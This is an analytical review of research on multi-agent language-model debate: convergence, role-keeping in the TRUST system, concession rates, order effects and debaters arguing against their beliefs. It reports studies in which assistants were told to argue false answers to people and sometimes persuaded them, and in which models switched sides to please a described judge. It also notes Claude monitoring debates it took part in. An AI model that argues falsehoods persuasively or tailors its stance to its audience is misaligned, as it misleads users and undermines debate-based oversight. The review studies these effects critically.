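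The critic's last turn is hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude wrote more kindly about the plan in turn six than in turn five, just when its prompt began to ask about agreement, but it kept its main objections. The prompt had also asked for remaining disagreements, so Claude was partly following instructions there too. Cox quotes no verdict from Gemini in turn five that would show whether it was already convinced before the request for synthesis. Questioning both models privately after turn five would have helped, as would running a second set of debates without the synthesis phase.

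This comparison matters because models often converge without being asked to. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, roughly 94% to 99% of groups that began in disagreement were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when the models only reflected on their answers.

Both critics had the same instructions, so the prompts do not explain why Gemini was persuaded and Claude was not. The models may differ. Claude did better in both roles, which fits Ko and Geiping's finding that Claude Haiku shifted its position much less than Gemini Flash when the two debated. The type of objection may also matter. A defender can answer a worry about bias by describing a safeguard, but no argument in a text debate can prove that an AI system's values are genuine, so a critic can maintain that objection however well the defender argues. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was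 only one plan and one debate per pairing.

Cox concludes that the debates showed no premature convergence and that every responder kept up substantive criticism to the end. Claude had a large part in that conclusion, since it debated in four of the six pairings, monitored all six, analysed the transcripts, chose representative quotations and drafted sections of the paper. To check the monitor, Cox had three Claude instances assess the same excerpt, and they agreed on what was happening in it. Their agreement shows consistency, but all three could share a preference for Claude's way of arguing. A better check would use a monitor from another model family and a human reader who did not know which model wrote each turn.

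### How much difference a request for consensus makes

Unlike Cox's study, Qian's study of tone compares friendly and hostile instructions with no tone instruction. The friendly instruction told models to "Prefer synthesis and consensus" and to concede readily when the other side had merit. It raised the share of replies reporting strong agreement by only 4 to 11 percentage points, because the models already reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies without it. The large gap in reported agreement between friendly and hostile instructions therefore came mostly from the hostile one. A request for synthesis could matter more in a debate like Cox's, where assigned sides give the models more to disagree about.

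Qian also found that strong agreement can signal a real change when it follows an objection. In 16 cases in debates between copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, one model leaned towards disagreement and the other then strongly agreed with it. The second model changed its answer every time. The same happened in all 19 such cases between different GPT-5.6 models, but in only 11 of 20 between models from different developers. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Its opponent argued that most people would take the survey question to be about real relationships, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". This suggests that Gemini's "I am now convinced" was more than politeness, although Gemini was an older model with a different prompt.

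A friendlier setting can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models discussed questions under different descriptions of their relationships. When the relationships were described as more positive, groups unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 32.0% of the questions they had initially disputed, up from 11.2%. Groups in which two of three models started with the right answer were no more likely to agree on a wrong one, so the additional errors came from the other groups.

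The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes experiments by Liang and colleagues in which instructions ranged from "must agree" to disagreement on every point. Performance was best with fairly high, but not total, disagreement, so asking for as much conflict as possible may not be the best remedy.

The prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend before a judge, but also tells it to "adopt valid points, and converge to the best-supported conclusion". A debater with the weaker answer cannot do both for long. If it changes sides, it abandons its assigned position but may still have followed the rest of the prompt. The debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids this conflict by forbidding debaters to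 concede.

### Counting concessions by role

To test whether critics generally have an advantage, researchers would need to have advocates and critics argue for many turns, without asking either to compromise, and count each side's concessions separately. Such counts are rare, and the closest experiments each lack part of this design.

Qian ran a supplementary test in which one model, the challenger, was privately instructed to oppose the conclusion it had just read. The other model, the recipient, was not told about the instruction and replied once before the debate ended. The test covered 300 cases, with pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. All the challengers' replies expressed disagreement, as instructed. Only 6.3% of recipients strongly agreed with the challenge, and 7.7% changed their answer, only slightly more than the 6.4% who changed it when the same debates continued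 without the instruction.

The critics in this test won few reversals, but they weakened one model's support for its own reasoning. Qwen rated its agreement with its earlier statement at 5.54 on a seven-point scale after reading the challenge, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text of about the same length. Inkling's ratings differed less, at 6.79 after the challenge and 6.99 after the filler. The test cannot show which role concedes more over a long debate, because the recipients were defending answers they had chosen and the challengers never had to face a reply.

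*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) does score each role separately, using an adjudicator's verdict on every exchange. A challenger gets 1 point if its critique is valid, loses 0.5 if the target's rebuttal is valid and gets nothing if the matter is unresolved. The target, which defends the claim, gets −1, 1 and 0.25 for the same three verdicts. Let v be the share of exchanges in which the critique is valid, r the share in which the rebuttal is valid, and u the share left unresolved. The average scores are

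challenger: v − 0.5r

target: r − v + 0.25u.

If each side wins 40% of exchanges and 20% are unresolved, the challenger's average score is 0.20 and the target's is 0.05. When the two sides win equally often, the challenger scores higher unless at least half of the exchanges are unresolved. A higher score for challengers would therefore not show that critics argue better. Neither score records whether anyone conceded.

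*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) counted a concession whenever a model explicitly abandoned a claim it had been assigned to argue for in a conversation with a person. Models conceded in 8.0% of conversations in which the assigned claim was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 in which it was true. Pressure from the other side cannot explain all of these concessions, because about a fifth were already in the model's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected a person who already agreed with it.

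## Advocates who turn into critics when the facts are against them

Assistants that had to argue a claim with people conceded almost exclusively when the claim was false. In April 2026, the data scientist Juergen Dietrich tested models that could also read evidence about the claim. He develops TRUST, a system in which language models with opposing roles assess political statements using a fact-check. Under its standard prompt, the critic kept to its role in 80% of texts and the defender in only 10%.

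The 70-point gap is weaker evidence that critics prevail than it appears, because the standard prompt favoured the critic. And when Dietrich tested the critic separately, it abandoned its role every time it scored a statement as factually sound.

### How TRUST assesses a statement

TRUST, described in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026), grades political statements from A to E. One model searches the web for evidence and passes its findings to three advocates. The critical advocate looks for weaknesses, the balanced one stays neutral, and the charitable one interprets the statement in its strongest plausible form. Each advocate scores the statement and explains its scores in 100 to 300 words.

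The advocates score each statement from −2 to +2 on three scales: factual quality, respect for opponents and social groups, and emotional appeal. A fixed rule takes the median of the three advocates' scores on each scale and converts the medians into a grade. If the critic gives a statement −1 for factual quality, the balanced advocate gives 0 and the charitable advocate gives +1, the median is 0. If the charitable advocate also gives −1, the median falls to −1, and no advocate argues for the statement.

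The charitable advocate defends the statement, but its task is easier than a debater's. It only has to look for what might be right or well meant in the statement, not argue that it is true.

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash is the critic, GPT-5.2 is the balanced advocate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the defender. If their scores differ enough, each advocate reads the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own.

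### Two measures of drift

To check whether advocates kept their roles, Dietrich had another model, Mistral Large, label each text critical, balanced or charitable. The labels depend on whether the text tries to legitimise the statement's position, delegitimise it, or do neither, and the classifier's prompt includes an instruction to judge the text's stance and not its vocabulary.

The three roles form a scale, with critical at 0, balanced at 1 and charitable at 2. Let r be the number of the assigned role and c_i the number of the role that the classifier reads in text i. For n texts, the Expected Drift Distance is

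EDD = (1/n) Σ |c_i − r|,

and the Directional Drift Index is

DDI = (1/n) Σ (c_i − r).

EDD measures how far, on average, the texts are from the assigned role. DDI also shows the direction of the drift, with negative values for drift towards the critical role and positive values for drift towards the charitable one.

For example, a charitable advocate might write ten texts, of which the classifier labels four as charitable, two as balanced and four as critical. Each charitable text has drifted by 0, each balanced one by 1 and each critical one by 2. The drift totals 10 across the ten texts, so EDD is 1.0. All of it is towards the critical role, so DDI is −1.0.

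EDD and DDI always have the same size for a defender or a critic, because a role at the end of the scale can drift in only one direction. They can differ for the balanced role, which can drift in both. For example, if a balanced advocate wrote three critical texts, four balanced ones and three charitable ones, EDD would be 0.6 and DDI would be 0.

Neither measure distinguishes mild drift from reversal, so the counts behind the averages are more useful. Ten balanced texts from a charitable advocate would get the same scores as the first example, 1.0 and −1.0, even though four texts in that example argue against the statement and none of the balanced ones would.

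### The gap under the standard prompt

Dietrich ran the full system five times on each of 30 English statements, producing 150 texts per role. The statements included claims that a $20 minimum wage will reduce poverty without significant job losses, that the death penalty deters violent crime, and that broad tariffs protect American workers.

| Assigned role | Critical texts | Balanced texts | Charitable texts | Share that kept the role |
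|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 120 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Balanced | 17 | 133 | 0 | 89% |
| Charitable | 69 | 66 | 15 | 10% |

The defender's EDD works out at 1.36, against 0.24 for the critic. Nearly half of the defender's texts were reversals.

Much of this may have been the defender following its instructions. The standard prompt told it to give the benefit of the doubt, but all three advocates also shared a rule: "When your training conflicts with the fact-check: the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence." Although the rule mentions the model's training and not its role, Dietrich describes it as a strict priority rule that puts the fact-check above the charitable reading when they conflict. Under that interpretation, a defender that wrote a critical text after reading a damaging fact-check was following its prompt.

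The same rule could hinder a critic, but only when the fact-check supported the statement. That was probably less common, since the critic gave negative factual scores in 94 of 150 runs when Dietrich later tested it alone. A critic also has the easier job, because it needs only one flaw to make its case.

The effects of role and model can't be separated in these figures because Claude wrote all the charitable texts and Gemini all the critical ones. Models differ in how much a role instruction changes their assessments. In the *Peer Identity Bias* experiment, Dietrich gave all three roles to one model at a time and counted how often the three sets of scores differed enough to trigger a second round. This happened in 135 of 150 runs with Gemini, 96 with Claude and 58 with GPT-5.2. On statements with a clear ideological direction, GPT-5.2's three advocates differed enough to trigger a second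 round in only 10 of 50 runs. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs, but Gemini might well have kept the charitable role more often than Claude did if assigned it.

### Asking for the valid core

Dietrich then wrote a new prompt telling the defender to search for "the valid core, the understandable intention, or the legitimate political context" even when the fact-check contradicted a statement. The defender still had to acknowledge contradictions honestly in its factual score, but now it had to use the fact-check to inform its assessment, not to override its charitable stance.

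With this prompt, Claude kept its role in 39% of English texts, up from 10%. The drift measures imply 58 charitable texts, 35 balanced ones and 57 critical ones, almost the same proportions as in the example of ten. The number of critical texts, which reverse the assigned role, fell from 69 to 57, so most of the new charitable texts replaced balanced ones.

The wording may explain only part of the improvement. The new test used a single advocate, whereas in the full system the defender could also read the critic's reasoning and revise its text. Running the old prompt with a single advocate would show how much of the change came from the wording.

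Mistral Large did much better with the same new prompt. It kept the charitable role in 96 of 144 texts (67%), drifted to the balanced role in 33 and reversed in 15. On a set of 30 German statements, Mistral reached 68% and the other model 48%. Dietrich concludes that role-keeping is robust to language, but the German statements were not translations of the English ones, so Mistral's similar totals come from different tasks. For example, the German set replaces a statement about university tuition fees with one about bringing all workers into a single public insurance scheme.

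Claude did worst on ideologically charged American policies, such as requiring photo ID to vote or banning transgender athletes from women's sports. It kept the charitable role in 18% of those texts, compared with 48% for economic and social policy and 50% for disputed empirical claims. Mistral kept it in 66%, 54% and 79%, respectively. Something other than the facts may make these positions harder for Claude to present sympathetically.

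One such reason may be a habit acquired in training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces instructions in which Anthropic asks a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, to give the best case that a position's defenders would make, even if the model strongly disagrees, but to finish with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 acquired a similar habit, it could defend a statement and then end with the case against it. A classifier might reasonably label the result balanced.

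### How much the supplied fact-check mattered

Dietrich did not run the same advocates with and without the evidence, so its effect can't be isolated. In the closest comparison, Dietrich replaced Gemini as the fact-checker with a model from the search company Perplexity.

| Defender and language | Gemini's fact-checks | Perplexity's fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 39% | 45% |
| Claude, German | 48% | 33% |
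| Mistral, English | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral, German | 68% | 69% |

Perplexity found an average of 2.5 contradictions per German statement, compared with Gemini's 1.3, and Claude kept its role less often on the German set. This would be expected if contrary evidence makes defenders abandon their role. But Mistral faced the same additional contradictions and kept its role just as often.

Only Claude's 15-point drop was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The evidence for a real difference is weaker than this p-value suggests, because Dietrich's test treats the 150 texts in each group as independent. They are five runs on each of 30 statements, and runs on the same statement tend to have the same result. With Gemini's fact-checks, for example, all five of Mistral's texts were charitable for half of the German statements, and all five were critical for the proposal to abolish public broadcasting.

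Some advocates may not have received a fact-check either. In a sample from the *Peer Identity Bias* experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had to assess the minimum-wage statement "without any provided fact-check", so it relied on its prior knowledge of the research. If that also happened in the tests of role-keeping, some of the drift came from the models' prior beliefs rather than from evidence they were given, as may happen with debaters whose beliefs oppose their assigned side.

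Dietrich allows for both causes, using "Epistemic Floor Effect" for cases where defenders fail because the fact-check contradicts a statement, and "Role-Prior Conflict" for cases where an advocate fails because its training knowledge contradicts its role. Dietrich treats both as forms of "Epistemic Role Override", in which a model's assessment of the facts outweighs its assigned role.

### Texts sorted by factual score

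The main support for this account comes from sorting the texts by their accompanying factual scores. A score of −1 means the advocate rated the statement factually weak, and +1 means it rated the statement fairly sound. All results below use Gemini's fact-checks, and the Claude and Mistral columns cover the English statements with the new prompt.

| Factual score | Claude as defender | Mistral as defender | Gemini as critic |
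|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | no texts | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| −1 | 0 of 75 (0%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| 0 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 32 of 55 (58%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| +1 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 54 of 57 (95%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| +2 | no texts | no texts | 0 of 22 (0%) |

Claude always kept the charitable role at +1 and never at −1. Gemini kept the critical role in most texts with negative scores and in none of the others. Dietrich concludes that prompts can shift where the override happens but can't eliminate it. That is plausible for Claude, but under the same prompt Mistral kept the charitable role in nearly a third of its texts at −1.

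Dietrich also says the two defenders failed differently, with Claude switching to the opposing stance and Mistral merely abandoning its own. Claude reversed far more often overall, but when Mistral scored a statement as weak (−1), it also reversed more often than it became neutral. Its DDI of −1.125 at that score implies that 14 of its 32 texts were critical and only 8 were balanced. Claude reversed in 57 of its 75 texts at the same score.

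Part of Mistral's lead comes from its more generous scores. It gave a score of −1 in 22% of its English runs, while Claude did so in 50%. If Claude had given each score as often as Mistral did, and behaved as before at each score, it would have kept its role in 59% of texts instead of 39%. If Mistral had given each score as often as Claude did, it would have kept its role in 54% instead of 67%. Mistral's lead is still real, though, because generous scoring is part of a charitable advocate's job.

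Models in other opposing roles also reach the same verdict in some settings and not in others. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert and had them judge whether supplied evidence supported a claim. Ji measured the correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors, where 1 means they erred on exactly the same items and 0 means no relationship. It ranged from 0.288 on a set of Wikipedia claims to 0.983 on a set whose items each joined four such claims. The panel rejected almost all the joined claims, including 96% of those the evidence supported. The advocate was allowed to reject a claim for clear contradiction or missing support, so its rejections did not break its role.

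### Whether refutation binds more than confirmation

Dietrich argues that contrary facts constrain a model more than supportive ones do, and compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample can refute a universal claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. Dietrich suggests that language models reproduce this asymmetry without explicit training on Popper's ideas.

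The evidence is the row for a score of −1, where Claude as defender kept its role in 0% of texts and Gemini as critic did so in 78%. A fact-check that contradicts the statement supports the critic's position, yet Dietrich takes the 78% to mean that a critic can sometimes hold its stance despite such a fact-check. The surprising result is the other 22% of texts, in which the critic failed to criticise a statement that it had itself scored as weak.

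The fair comparison for a defender facing contrary facts is a critic facing supportive facts. Claude, the defender, kept its charitable role in none of its 75 texts at −1, and Gemini, the critic, kept its critical role in none of its 54 texts at +1 and +2. Gemini failed more completely, since all 54 of its texts were reversals, compared with 76% of Claude's. Claude was also more reliable when the facts favoured its side, keeping its role in 100% of texts, compared with 83% for Gemini.

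Across all scores, the critic kept its role in 78 of 150 texts (52%), compared with 39% and 67% for the two defenders. It reversed in 62 texts, slightly more than Claude did. This test did not reproduce the 80% that Gemini achieved as critic in the full system, or most of the gap between the roles.

Because this comparison uses different models for the two roles, it can't establish that refutation and confirmation have equal force, but it does remove the main evidence that they differ. The analogy with Popper is also loose, because the asymmetry depends on the form of a claim. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white and proves the claim that some are black. Most statements in TRUST are about the average effects of policies, which a single case can neither prove nor refute.

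Results from experiments outside TRUST are mixed. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a fact-checking model's verdict agreed with the justification in its input 85.6% of the time when the justification refuted the claim, but only 26.6% of the time when it supported the claim. The paper attributes this mainly to wording. Even after the researchers masked words that gave away the verdict, refutations still contained clear signals such as "hoax" and "fake news", while supporting passages tended to be hedged. The model may also have learned that claims under fact-checking are usually false. Either explanation could apply to TRUST's fact-checks, even if models have no special sensitivity to counterexamples.

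Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested arguments instead of fact-checks. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, rated their agreement with 62 political propositions on a scale from −2 to +2 and were given an argument for or against each one. When the argument was in the first message, supporting arguments changed the ratings more than refuting arguments did in three of the four models. When it came after the model had answered, refuting arguments changed the ratings more in all four.

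But those averages count movement in either direction. In the second setting, supporting arguments still produced more net movement towards their own side than refuting arguments did in three of the four models. Llama's average rating rose by 0.67 after supporting arguments and fell by 0.33 after refuting ones. If refutation were generally the stronger influence, Kaur's results should have shown a larger effect for it in both settings and by both measures.

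Safety training can also make models worse at defending than at attacking, even when the prompt contains no evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write passages supporting or refuting each of 500 claims. It refused at least once for 94 claims (18.8%) when asked to support them and for 2 (0.4%) when asked to refute them. For example, it refused to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Their baseline fact-checking system judged two-thirds of the 500 claims false, so requests for support were more often requests for misinformation. TRUST's statements are mostly ordinary political positions, but a milder form of the same reluctance could weaken a charitable advocate without affecting a critic.

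### Who scored the facts and who read the texts

The advocates assigned the factual scores themselves. A model that judges a statement to be weak will tend to give it a low score and write a critical text, so low scores and critical texts would occur together even if the fact-check had no influence. The score may measure little more than the text's stance. Gemini gave the highest factual score in 22 of the 150 runs in which it was assigned to criticise the statement, which suggests that it had already departed from its assigned role when it chose the score. Researchers could instead have people score each fact-check before any advocate reads it. A better test would be to give the same advocate the same statement with either a supportive or a contrary fact-check, and compare the texts.

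The labels also depend on a single model. Dietrich counts the assigned role as the correct label, so a text the classifier mislabels looks the same in the results as one that drifted from its role. This matters for the new prompt, which required defenders to acknowledge contradictions. A defender can admit a statement's errors and then explain the concern behind it without leaving the role, but the classifier could still label the text balanced or critical.

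Mistral Large classified its own texts as well as those of Claude and Gemini, and its own texts produced the best result for any defender. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that earlier research on summaries found that models prefer text they generated themselves. Preferring one's own summaries is different from tending to read one's own texts as charitable, so the size and direction of any bias here are unknown. Mistral's lead over Claude still needs to be checked with a different classifier.

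In a study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the final verdicts on 300 claims varied with the model that audited the evidence, but barely with the models that proposed it. Two models proposed quotations for and against each claim, and the auditing model judged each quotation without knowing which model had proposed it or which side it was meant to help.

The texts in TRUST are also short assessments, so they show whether a model takes up a role more than whether it can sustain one. A charitable advocate that writes a critical text in its first response is not yielding to an opponent's arguments, because it has not read any yet. Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates put a different kind of pressure on their models, with many replies but no fact-check.

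The second round in TRUST is a little closer to an exchange. In the *Peer Identity Bias* experiment, Dietrich measured how far advocates moved their scores towards the average of the other two after reading their reasoning. With the usual three different models, the average movement was 0.35 points across all roles and scales, but the critic moved its factual scores by only 0.10 points. With Claude in every role, the critic moved them by 0.02, and with Gemini in every role it did not move them on average. These critics kept their view of the facts after reading a more generous one, but without the same figures for the charitable advocate, we can't tell whether defenders are any less steady.

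## Debaters assigned claims they do not believe

A fact-check can make a defender abandon its role, and the model's own opinion might do the same without any new evidence in the prompt. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral and other contested questions. They recorded each model's opinion before the debates, then compared how well it argued for and against that opinion.

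The study examined the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments treated a debater as lying whenever it defended the wrong answer. But a debater may believe the wrong answer, in which case it isn't lying and may argue as well as its opponent.

### What the models believed

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, most of them short moral scenarios. Some were real dilemmas. Others, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, had an answer few people would dispute. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, taking a clear side in no more than 50 words. The most frequent answer counted as the model's prior belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped those on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

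They also measured how much the answers varied when they repeated a question, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of a model's answers in category k. The categories were the two sides and a refusal to choose. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and an even three-way split scores ln 3, or about 1.10. This check used six answers per question, so a single dissenting answer gives 0.45. GPT-4o averaged 0.0124, which is what it would score if it had dissented once on four of the 145 questions and never on the rest. The other averages ran from 0.0106 to 0.0207.

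The models' answers were very stable, but Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. A model may repeat an answer because training made it the safe thing to write. The researchers also dropped questions that drew unstable answers, so their results apply to firm opinions. A model with no settled view may find both sides equally easy to argue.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before some of the debates, one model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the model's belief. In one case the model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who leaned towards vigilante justice.

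When the models were given a description of the judge, they often switched to the side that judge would like. Without a description, they rarely departed from their earlier answers. So the side a model chooses can reflect its audience more than its belief. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they faced no opponent, while the two GPT models switched more often in debates.

Carro and colleagues sorted the consultancy results by whether the model had chosen its position and whether the position matched its belief. Models won more often when the position matched their belief, whether they had chosen the position or been assigned it. This effect was strongest for o3. It is still unclear whether choosing a side has an effect of its own.

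Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates under instructions to be objective and did not play the character in the description. A debater that tailored its case to a vindictive reader was therefore writing for a different judge from the one that gave the verdict. Since the description favoured the side that the choosing model did not believe, this mismatch may have hurt that side more.

### More wins, but weaker arguments

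In the main set of debates, both sides wrote at the same time, for three rounds of about 200 words each. Every pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders. The strongest debater, o3, won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Claude won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini.

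Carro and colleagues converted these results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If debater A has rating E_A and debater B has rating E_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

The ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. o3's 199-point lead over Gemini implies that it should win 76% of their debates, close to the 80% it actually won.

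To isolate the effect of belief, the researchers then rated each model as two players, one that argued for its beliefs and one that argued against them. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their beliefs. In a second set of debates, where the two sides took turns, Claude was about as strong as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but its overall rating was much lower because it did so much worse when it argued against them. o3 was strong partly because it could argue well against its beliefs.

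When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared the quality of the arguments, however, it more often preferred those written against the debater's belief. Carro and colleagues gave it pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against. GPT-5-chat did not know which was which. The preference held for all four debaters on clarity, relevance and use of evidence. GPT-5-chat also rated the arguments against the debater's belief as slightly more attacking.

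Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may resemble lying, which takes people more effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories. They are unsure whether this applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. On average, it picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its 24 verdicts, even though the models kept changing sides. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's beliefs played a substantial part.

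In the personal trainer example, both debaters and the judge probably believe that the trainer should be honest. The debater arguing for honesty would then have the judge's belief on its side. It could win about 85% of the time even if every model argued both sides equally well, and the loser might have written the better case.

The win rates are therefore weak evidence that models argue worse against their beliefs, and the quality ratings suggest that they don't. A fairer test would use a judge known to hold the opposite answer to the debaters', or pairs of debaters who disagreed before the debate. Neither the win rates nor the quality ratings measure whether debaters kept defending their assigned side. The prompts told them not to concede or abandon it, but Carro and colleagues did not count how often any of them did so anyway.

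### The last word

When debaters take turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before writing its own. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's arguments, but the first speaker can answer only two because the debate ends with the second speaker's third argument.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker won more than half the debates in every pairing of models. Each pairing had 290 debates, so without an order effect the second speaker should have won about 145, with a standard deviation of 8.5. A total above 161 would be unlikely by chance, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker's total was well above that.

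Some of this advantage may come from the sides the models defended rather than the order in which they spoke. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, and the second speaker got the side that was left. Suppose both models believe the trainer should be honest, and the judge is described as admiring bluffing. The first speaker picks bluffing, and the second has to defend honesty. Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the models' places exchanged, but the new first speaker would also pick bluffing. The second speaker would defend honesty both times, and a judge that favours honesty would give it both wins.

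An older study avoids this problem. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had models judge debates between people on debate.org. They balanced the sample so that each side opened and closed equally often, and so that the closing side had won half the debates by audience vote. When they labelled the sides A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the closing side as the winner in 816 of 1,284 debates, or 64%. With three other sets of labels, the figure ranged from 63% to 67%. GPT-4 also favoured the closing side. Human voters may have a similar bias, since the side against the motion, which often spoke last, won 55% to 63% of the site's debates. The models used as judges in these two studies are all old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

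In discussions with no assigned sides and no judge, speaking first seems to be an advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the group's answer. On some questions, the strong and weak models had given different answers alone, and the group then adopted one of the two. In these cases, the group adopted the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when the strong model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Groups were also slightly less accurate when the strong model spoke last, at 66.4% against 68.8%.

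When the strong model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable recovered some of its lost influence, which rose by 9.6 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Instructing it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1 points. Combining a less agreeable strong model with more agreeable weak models gave the strong model still more influence but lowered accuracy, perhaps because the weak models stopped contributing useful objections.

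Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the opposite result. In that experiment, the models' views were already written, and those that came later in the prompt had more influence.

These findings are compatible if speaking order has two effects. An early speaker influences what the others write, which helps when they are free to adopt its answer. The last speaker has an advantage with anyone who reads the finished text. In an assigned debate, the opponent can't adopt the first speaker's answer without abandoning its role, so speaking first should help little. Speaking last should still help, because the judge reads the finished transcript.

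The critic always has the last word in any format where the defender writes first, the critic replies and both have the same number of turns. If a judge gives 64% of wins to the closing side, critics who argue no better than defenders will win 64% of debates. Researchers can correct for this by letting the defender close half the debates. Suppose the critic wins 70% of the debates that it closes and 42% of those that the defender closes. Order then accounts for a difference of 28 points, and averaging the two rates gives the critic a win rate of about 56% without that effect.

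A debate in which the defender opens and the critic closes can make the defender look steadier than it is. If each side has n turns, the defender replies to only n − 1 objections, because it can't answer the last one. If it has a chance h of giving way each time it replies, the share of defenders still holding their position at the end is (1 − h)^(n−1). If the critic opens and the defender closes, the share is (1 − h)^n. With h = 0.1 and three turns each, these shares are 81% and 73%. A critic that speaks last may win more verdicts but get fewer concessions.

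### Conceding a false claim to a person

Most of the evidence on open concessions comes from conversations with people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The assistant was told which answer to argue for. It was also told that it could make false statements and that participants had consented to temporary deception, so it had less reason to object on ethical grounds. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

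Overall, models defending false claims conceded in 8.0% of conversations. About a fifth of all concessions came in the first message, but models defending false claims still conceded more often when the person had started out disagreeing with them (11.0% of conversations) than when the person had started out agreeing (2.6%).

Models rarely persuaded people after conceding. Among people who initially disagreed, 71% adopted the assigned answer if the model kept arguing for it, compared with 8% if the model conceded. The concession itself probably explains only part of this difference, because someone who argues well enough to win a concession would have been hard to persuade anyway.

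One puzzle produced 48% of all the models' concessions. In it, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is on what day it is half as big as it will be on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5. If the starter's size on day 10 is S, it is S/2 on day 9 and only S/32 on day 5. Working forwards from the false answer reveals the error just as quickly, because a starter that is S/2 on day 5 reaches S on day 6 and 16S by day 10.

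In the sourdough puzzle, almost any attempt to explain the false answer day by day exposes the mistake, and models that had to defend that answer conceded 54% of the time. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. Without the sourdough puzzle, the concession rate for false claims would fall from 8.0% to about 4.5%. How easily a model can hold a false position therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a short calculation refutes it.

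Concessions also became more common as a session went on. Among conversations with a false assigned claim, the rate rose from 1.9% in the first conversation to 13.3% in the fifth. All five conversations stayed in the model's context, and models may follow their instructions less closely as the context grows. But in one experiment, the fifth question always paired a model assigned a false claim with a person who was confidently right, which would raise the rate regardless of context length.

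GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had already removed the sourdough puzzle and other questions that drew many concessions, which made its task easier. However, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of false-claim conversations on the remaining questions. At that rate, GPT-5 would have conceded about ten times. Human advocates in the same experiment conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, and 41% of those concessions came in the first message. GPT-5, a 2025 model older than today's strongest models, was thus better than people at sticking to an assigned falsehood.

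Counts of open concessions miss some failures. In a separate check, the researchers found that models failed to argue for their assigned answer, with or without saying so, in 3.5% of their conversations. Only 30% of those cases had been counted as concessions. Among people who had started out disagreeing, 18% were persuaded when the model failed to argue its side, compared with 68% otherwise.

The models could answer the questions correctly when asked directly, so they usually did not believe the false claims. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a claim being false from the effect of the model not believing it. The human advocates are more informative because they had answered the questions themselves before being randomly assigned a side. On the final question, they persuaded 50% of people when arguing for their own answer and 48% when arguing against it.

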